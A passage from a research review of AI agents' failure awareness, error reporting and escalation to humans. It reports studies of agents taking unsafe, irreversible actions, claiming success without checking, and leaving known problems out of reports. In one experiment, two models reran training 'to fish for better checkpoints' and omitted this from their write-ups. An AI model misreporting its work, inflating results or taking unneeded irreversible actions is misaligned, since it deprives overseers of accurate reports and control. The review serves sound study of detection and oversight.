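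In a wider audit, AI judges read the logs and identified 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent had acknowledged no risk for 97% of the actions. The count is uncertain because the two judge models disagreed more about safety than about anything else they assessed.

Damage can also build up over many edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers and music notation. They paired each edit with its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into files by category and then merging them, so a model that made no mistakes would end up with the original document.

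After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and all 19 models averaged about 50%. The best three had corrupted only 3% to 6% after the first two edits, so a user who checked the early work and then stopped checking would have missed most of the damage. Python code was an exception, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Four of the models did slightly worse when given tools for handling files and running code.

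Laban and colleagues call this corruption silent, but they scored only the documents, not the models' messages, so their results don't show how often the models flagged it. Each edit also took place in a new session without the original document, so a model could have checked its own edit but could not have detected most of the earlier damage. An agent with access to the document's history could compare the current version with earlier ones.

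### Why the errors go unreported

An agent that doesn't report an error may never have checked the work, may have checked and missed the error, or may have found the error and left it out. Its estimate of failure is wrong in the first two cases, but in the third it has the right information and doesn't act on it. The final report can be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from the agent's earlier actions or reasoning.

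Comparisons of agents' reports with records show that the agents often had the evidence they needed. On OverclaimBench, for example, the transcript of an agent working alone contained the output of every file it had opened. But neither OverclaimBench nor Advani's counts can show whether an agent consulted that evidence before reporting.

Some evidence suggests that agents did not check their results. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success in customer service, it typically reasoned that the action should have worked, without verifying that it had. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents it starts) "without verifying them". Unverified claims from subagents cannot fully explain the misreporting, because the GPT-5.6 models misreported nearly all their incomplete reviews even when the researchers prohibited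 delegation.

A directed check would probably catch many of these errors. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the coding agents' reports and the logs that preceded them. It found 60% of the unfaithful claims when asked whether it could find any, and 87% when told to compare each claim with the log, guided by a list of common errors. However, the agents that wrote the reports may have been weaker models, and a model checking its own report might be biased toward its earlier decisions.

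Rahman and colleagues come closest to measuring whether agents notice their errors. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and judge models then read the agent's later reasoning for any sign that it had recognised the mistake. The judge models found no such sign in 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. When agents did notice, they usually did so after an error message, and they caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

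Agents did not always recover from mistakes they noticed. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests exposed problems the agents had missed. Agents doing terminal work usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks, and the researchers attribute this to poorer feedback.

Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on self-detection as directional. They consider their measure a lower bound, but an agent could notice a mistake without writing about it, which would make the 38.5% too high. The measure shows whether an agent acknowledged a mistake, but not whether an agent that missed one had checked its work, or whether the agent told the user.

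They also report that 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct. A user who glanced at the end of such a run's log would see nothing wrong, but this doesn't show that the agent claimed success. Most steps in these runs were correct, so a correct last step is not surprising.

Some errors are hard to detect even for a model that is looking for them. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 600 software runs, of which 51% had failed, and identified only 32% of the failures. About 46% of the runs it judged correct had failed. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct.

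Determining whether an agent withheld a problem it knew about requires its private reasoning as well as its report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) draws on both for an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a better method for training language models. Neither came close to the human-designed method used for comparison. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention them at all. Failure to notice the problem cannot explain these omissions, but Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were deliberately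 cheating, confused or behaving incoherently.

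## Making escalation follow the risk of failure

Sometimes one sentence in the prompt is enough to make an agent ask more often, but it is harder to make it ask about the tasks it would fail. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, would fail 30 of them, and asks about 10% of the tasks in each group. If a new prompt raises that to 50% in both groups, the agent catches 15 failures and asks 50 questions, which is what asking about a random half of the tasks would achieve on average. If the prompt raises the rate to 50% only on the tasks the agent would fail, it catches the same 15 failures with 22 questions.

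So a repair needs to be checked separately on the attempts that fail and the attempts that succeed. Kaddour and colleagues ran this check on a new prompt for their reviewing agents.

### Doubting the right patches

With the new prompt, the reviewer had to look for bugs and failure modes before estimating whether a patch worked. This "adversarial review" cut average overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues then compared the two estimates for each patch to see where confidence had fallen.

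| Model | Drop on patches that passed | Drop on patches that failed | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, adversarial review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Adversarial review lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by the same amount on good and bad patches and did not improve its ranking of them. It reduced the model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but simple recalibration of the standard estimates had already reduced it to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on patches that failed than on those that succeeded, which is what a useful repair should do. But with so few successful patches, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

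The adversarial prompt improved the estimate for a failed patch that was meant to make a book identifier appear in Open Library's search results. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer followed the code further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave it 25%. On the faulty authentication patch, however, the adversarial reviewer's estimate was still 85%, compared with the standard reviewer's 92%. An adversarial review also cost about twice as much, $0.52 instead of $0.23.

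A more pessimistic estimate can also be worse at ranking patches. Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates made before the work with those made after it. Taking the lower of the two improved GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 and left its AUROC at 0.57. Taking the higher raised the calibration error slightly, to 0.44, but gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best of any method for that model. The margins of error are wide here too, but a team that chose between the two by calibration alone would have picked the one that ranked patches worse.

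A different approach is to learn the estimate from past failures. Shaikh tied the success of self-escalation to the accuracy of the agent's estimates, and left open whether the token signals of current models are accurate enough. *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) combines such signals with others. Its agent runs on a small model with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a router can hand any step to a much stronger model. The router is a small neural network that estimates, at each step, the probability that the run will fail if the small model continues. It uses 15 measurements, including how uncertain the model's token probabilities are, how much its candidate actions differ, how an automatic checker scores them and how far the run has gone. The router is trained with the Brier score, which rewards estimates close to the true probability of failure.

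On terminal tasks, the small models succeeded 81.1% of the time alone and 93.3% with the learned router, which sent 33.9% of calls to the stronger model. A simpler rule-based router had to escalate 66.0% of calls to reach about the same success rate, which is good evidence that the learned router was better at choosing which calls to escalate. In a household text game, success rose from 64.6% to 98.2% with 41.7% of calls escalated, not far above the 35.4% that a router with perfect knowledge would have needed.

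Hemadri and colleagues had only 89 terminal tasks and held out 15% of them, about 13, for testing. Their training labels were also crude, because every step of a failed run counted as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. A router can do well on such labels by recognising hard tasks, the same shortcut that inflated the pooled scores of early failure monitors. The labels also record only that the small model failed, not whether the stronger one would have succeeded, so the router estimates the failure probability $f$ and ignores the repair rate $r$.

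To train such a router, a company would need logs of complete runs, with known outcomes, from the exact model it deploys. For this reason, Hemadri and colleagues froze the small model before training the router. If a provider updates the model every few months, the old logs describe failures that the new model may not repeat.

### Repairing the decision rule

A good estimate of the chance of failure helps only if the agent compares it with the stakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to improve that comparison by telling models that a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation, and by letting them reason for longer. The prompt also gave the accuracy of the hint, so the right choice was to escalate whenever that accuracy was below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

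| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost of an error added | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes. With longer reasoning alone, it predicted outcomes more accurately but escalated less, and it implemented too many of its own decisions. GPT-5-mini gained from each change separately, perhaps because its lowest setting still allows a little reasoning. Needless escalations count as errors, so the models could not have achieved these gains simply by escalating every decision. However, the published scores do not separate needless escalations from missed ones.

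The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that subtracted the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, then multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio. If the result was above 1, the correct answer was to escalate. The fine-tuned model made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of cases across six cost ratios and several wordings, including on film preferences, which it had not seen in training.

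Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the model made the right choice only about 84% of the time on hotel bookings and loans. It still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model decides when to escalate. The six cost ratios were 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, which put the thresholds for acting at 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. A model that writes "80%" for every case will act on everything at a ratio of 2 and escalate everything at 8 or above, and most of those choices will be right. The decision depends on the case only at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, and there the model was right 48% to 68% of the time. It correctly escalated more as the ratio rose, but it could not identify which cases to escalate.

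A deployed agent is almost never told how likely it is to succeed. A bug report, for example, doesn't include the fact that the agent fixes this kind of bug 91% of the time. Fine-tuning gave the model a sound decision rule, but not the probability estimate needed to apply it.

A prompt can also change how often a model abstains without improving how it decides when to abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Each prompt stated a threshold, and the model was supposed to answer only if its chance of being right exceeded that threshold.

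With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. This increase doesn't show that the models had become careful, because raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with the line in place changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points. Without the line, a higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Some models made decisions that no fixed belief could explain on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one.

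Giving the models the probability did not help much either. Moon told them how likely a candidate answer was to be right, stated the threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0. These are small models, and GPT-5-mini clearly does better when it can reason. The result is still a reason for caution about any report that a prompt or a training method "improved abstention", because the abstention rate can go from 20% to 91% while the threshold has no effect.

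Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B on the decisions that the rule called for. When the training used two thresholds, the model did not follow new ones consistently, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. When the training used four, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because it often disagreed with the rule. The fine-tuned Qwen was probably near-perfect because it could copy the probability from the prompt, while OLMo had to supply its own.

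If a model can't be relied on to apply the rule, ordinary software can make the decision instead. In the RiskEval experiments, Wang and colleagues discarded each model's own decision and made it abstain whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold for the penalty. On a sample of 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, average scores at penalties of 10 or more rose for all ten models, by 0.31 to 0.69 on a scale where a wrong answer loses nearly 1 point.

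All of those improved scores were still below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, but its average stated confidence was so far below every threshold that the imposed rule must have made it abstain almost every time. The rule raised scores mostly by making the models abstain, because their confidence wasn't good enough to pick out the few questions they could answer.

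The models were right more often on the easier GPQA Diamond questions, so the rule had more correct answers to keep. Averaged over all penalties, it raised GPT-5-nano's score from 0.16 to 0.26 and GPT-5-mini's from 0.25 to 0.32, both well above the score for always abstaining.

An outside rule can also use a recalibrated signal instead of the raw stated confidence. Moon did this with P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, after fitting it to questions with known answers. The software guarantees that raising the threshold never increases the number of answers. When P(True) was fitted on the same questions used for the test, it clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%, but its advantage was uncertain at 75%. When it was fitted on one set of trivia questions and applied to a set with more obscure subjects, it did worse than the line at 75%. A user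 who imposes a threshold therefore needs outcomes from tasks like those the agent will face, as well as a figure for the harm an error would cause.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) leaves the decision to the model but puts a corrected probability in its prompt. In the paper's first test, one of three boxes holds a prize, and the model can either pick a box or first check one, which shrinks the prize by a known factor. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of games when the prompt omitted each box's probability of holding the prize, and in 94% when the prompt included it. With reasoning switched off, the figure was 20% even with the probabilities.

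The jump to 94% shows that a small model can do the reasoning once it has the probabilities. The jump is only weak evidence about self-knowledge, because nobody could have worked out the best strategy without them.

The more realistic tests gave much smaller gains. In one, the model could answer an obscure factual question from memory or search first, with a penalty for searching that varied by question. Ding and colleagues asked the model for its confidence and corrected it using questions with known answers, which cut the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. Including the corrected confidence in the prompt raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. The model searched slightly more overall (65% of questions, up from 61%), but it also made a sensible change by shifting its searches towards questions where the penalty was lower.

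The small gain is unsurprising because the correction, isotonic regression, corrects how high the confidence estimates are but can't reverse their order. If the model states higher confidence on a question it will get wrong than on one it will get right, the corrected confidence for the first question will still be equal or higher.

In the other test, the agent had to read a data file with only the file's name as a clue to its format. It could check the format first, for a small penalty, or run its code straight away. An agent trained with reinforcement learning alone always checked first, whatever the penalties. When the agent also received probabilities from a small program trained to guess formats from file names, it sometimes ran the code first, and did so less often as the penalty for failed code rose. Its reward was 3.5% higher (0.268 against 0.259). The agents in these tests used a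 search engine or a format check rather than asking a person, but deciding whether to ask a person is the same kind of choice.

### Training and instructing agents to ask

An agent with a perfect threshold still can't ask about a problem it hasn't noticed. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model directly to notice missing details, using the tasks described earlier. They trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning. Database queries and software repairs each had 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks. A question about a planted gap earned 0.3 points, and a useless or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end, the agent also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

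In the blog post *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that Ask-F1 improved by 28 percentage points on database queries and 17 on software repairs. Task success also rose. Agents trained on only one of these two kinds of task also asked better questions on the other, though these gains were smaller.

Precision and recall both improved, so a larger share of the agent's questions hit a gap and it found more of the gaps. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues conclude that it learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. That may be true, but the tasks can't rule out simpler explanations. Every task in the benchmark, in both training and testing, has three to five gaps, so the agent always needs to ask something. An agent that learned to keep looking because several things are always missing would improve on both measures and carry the habit from database tasks to software tasks.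 So would an agent that learned to word questions in the way the simulated person accepts. Running the trained agent on versions of the same tasks with no gaps would show how often it now asks unnecessarily.

The reward also has a threshold built into it. With four gaps in a task, finding one earns 0.3 for the question plus 0.25 at the end, while a useless question costs 0.1. Asking pays when

$$0.55\,p > 0.1\,(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 15\%,$$

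where $p$ is the chance that the question hits a gap. Nothing in that calculation depends on how much damage a wrong guess would do. Task success is not part of the reward at all. An agent trained this way has no reason to ask more readily about a production database than about a draft, and a company that wanted it to would have to put the stakes into the reward.

Instructions are an easier way to change how an agent asks questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested complete agent products, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, on HiL-Bench tasks. With their standard settings, Codex solved 7% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts and Claude Code solved 3%. The researchers then added a guide on when and how to ask, stronger wording in the system prompt and a new tool for asking a person questions.

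Codex reached its highest success rate, 53%, when the instructions ordered it to ask questions and warned "you will fail this task if you do not ask". Its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording raised Claude Code's success rate only to 12%, with 0.9 extra questions on average. The original instructions had also let the agents skip a question if they could find the answer in the code, and Claude Code apparently did so freely. Removing that permission helped Claude Code more than the warning did, raising its success rate by about a fifth, but its best result was still only 15%. The removal did not help Codex, which was already asking about as many questions as it was going to.

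Some of these gains may have come from the new tool rather than the instructions, because the products' own question tools were sometimes discouraged or blocked once the agent began to write code. The surrounding software matters. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software repairs in the benchmark's own, simpler setup and 7% in Codex, although the two sets of tasks may not be identical.

The results can't show whether Codex is now better at judging when to ask. The warning that the agent will fail if it doesn't ask is true in HiL-Bench because the designers selected tasks that make it true. On ordinary work it is often false, and forced questions did not raise GPT-6 Astra's scores in PersonaCUABench. Before copying the Codex instructions into a real product, a team would want to know how many questions they produce on tasks where nothing is missing. Trinh and colleagues also report that even with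 the best instructions, all the products still failed to ask about many gaps, and that wording that helps one product can make another worse.

### Guarantees from outside the model

The methods so far try to make the agent or its signal better. Another family of methods accepts the signal as it is and sets the cutoff for asking so that errors stay below a chosen rate. KnowNo, the robot planner that asked about ambiguous instructions, used the best-known of these, conformal prediction. With a limit of 10% on errors and 19 example situations, it works like this:

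1. For each example, record the probability that the model gave to the action that was in fact right, and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the right action surprised the model.
2. Sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest and take the 18th. In general, with $n$ examples and an error limit $\varepsilon$, take number $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up.
3. Suppose that score is 0.85. In a new situation, keep every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 15%.
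4. If one action remains, carry it out. If several remain, ask.

If the model gives 50% to the plastic bowl, 40% to the metal one and 10% to everything else, two actions have probabilities above 15%, so the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 90%, the robot goes ahead.

If the new situation is drawn in the same way as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places among the old scores. It therefore has an 18/20 chance of falling in the lowest 18, and whenever it does, the right action is among those kept. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, which is why KnowNo could meet it with a poor model by asking for help more often.

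For an agent that writes software, the conditions are hard to meet. The possible patches don't form a short list with exactly one right answer. Somebody has to label at least 99 examples for an error limit of 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the cutoff has to admit every action. New tasks must also resemble the old ones, and they stop doing so when a team starts a new project. Even when the conditions are met, the limit applies only to the average error rate. An agent with a 10% error rate can make almost no errors on easy tasks and many on hard ones, so the guarantee alone does not make the agent ask more often when it is more likely to fail.

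Kiyani and colleagues designed an online method that learns the cutoff as the agent works and avoids two of these conditions. It needs no labelled examples in advance, and it works for any sequence of tasks, even if they change over time. The user chooses a limit $\alpha$ on missed support, which is the share of tasks the agent did alone out of those where help would have improved the result.

For each task, the agent first produces an output, and a scoring program estimates how likely help is to improve it. If the score is at or above the current cutoff $\lambda$, the agent asks for help. If the score is below it, the agent still asks with a small probability $\mu$. The method depends on these random requests because only they reveal whether help would have mattered on tasks the agent would otherwise handle alone, much as forced attempts reveal whether the agent would have failed.

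After each question, somebody compares the output with help to the output without it. If help made no real difference, the cutoff stays where it is. If it did, the cutoff moves:

- When the score was at or above the cutoff, the cutoff rises by $\eta\alpha$, where $\eta$ is a step size, so the agent will ask slightly less.
- When the score was below the cutoff and the question came from the random check, the cutoff falls by $\frac{\eta}{\mu}(1-\mu-\alpha)$, so the agent will ask more.

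With $\eta = 0.01$, $\mu = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 20\%$, each rise in the cutoff is 0.002 and each fall is 0.07. The falls are larger partly because each random discovery stands for about ten similar tasks that nobody checked. The rises and falls cancel out on average when the share of missed support equals $\alpha$.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of missed support is no higher than

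$$\alpha + \frac{1+2\eta/\mu}{\eta N} + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\mu N}} + \frac{4\ln(4/\delta)}{3\mu N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks so far on which help would have mattered. The extra terms shrink as $N$ grows, but slowly. With $\mu = 10\%$, $\eta = 0.05$ and 95% certainty, 1,000 such tasks give a limit of $\alpha$ plus 69 percentage points, which is close to no guarantee at all. It takes about 100,000 to bring the margin down to 6 points. In the experiments the error settled near its target much sooner, as usually happens with worst-case bounds, but a small team should not expect the theorem itself to protect it.

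The guarantee holds for any scoring program, but a poor one leads to more questions. To compare signals, Kiyani and colleagues set the limit to the level each model achieved when it decided for itself whether to ask, then counted the questions. Scores learned from the wording of the task needed fewer questions than the model's own decisions in all 12 combinations of model and task, and the same scores combined with the model's confidence needed fewer in 11.

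By the test introduced with adversarial review, this is a real improvement, because the agents asked for help less often without missing more chances for it. The published comparison uses the best-performing version of each score, which somewhat favours the method. Because the scores are based on the task rather than the agent's progress, they probably reflect which kinds of task benefit from help. They would not show that a particular run had gone wrong.

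The method needs to know whether help improved the output. In the experiments, an answer key or a reference plan settled this. For a patch, somebody would have to finish and test two versions, one written with the engineer's help and one without. The engineer also has to answer random questions about work that is probably fine, one in ten of the low-scoring tasks in the example above. If some of the unaided actions are irreversible, the method detects missed requests for help only after they could have caused lasting damage. The limit on missed support is again an average over all tasks, so an agent could stay within it while never asking for the help it needs with the production database, as long as such tasks are rare.
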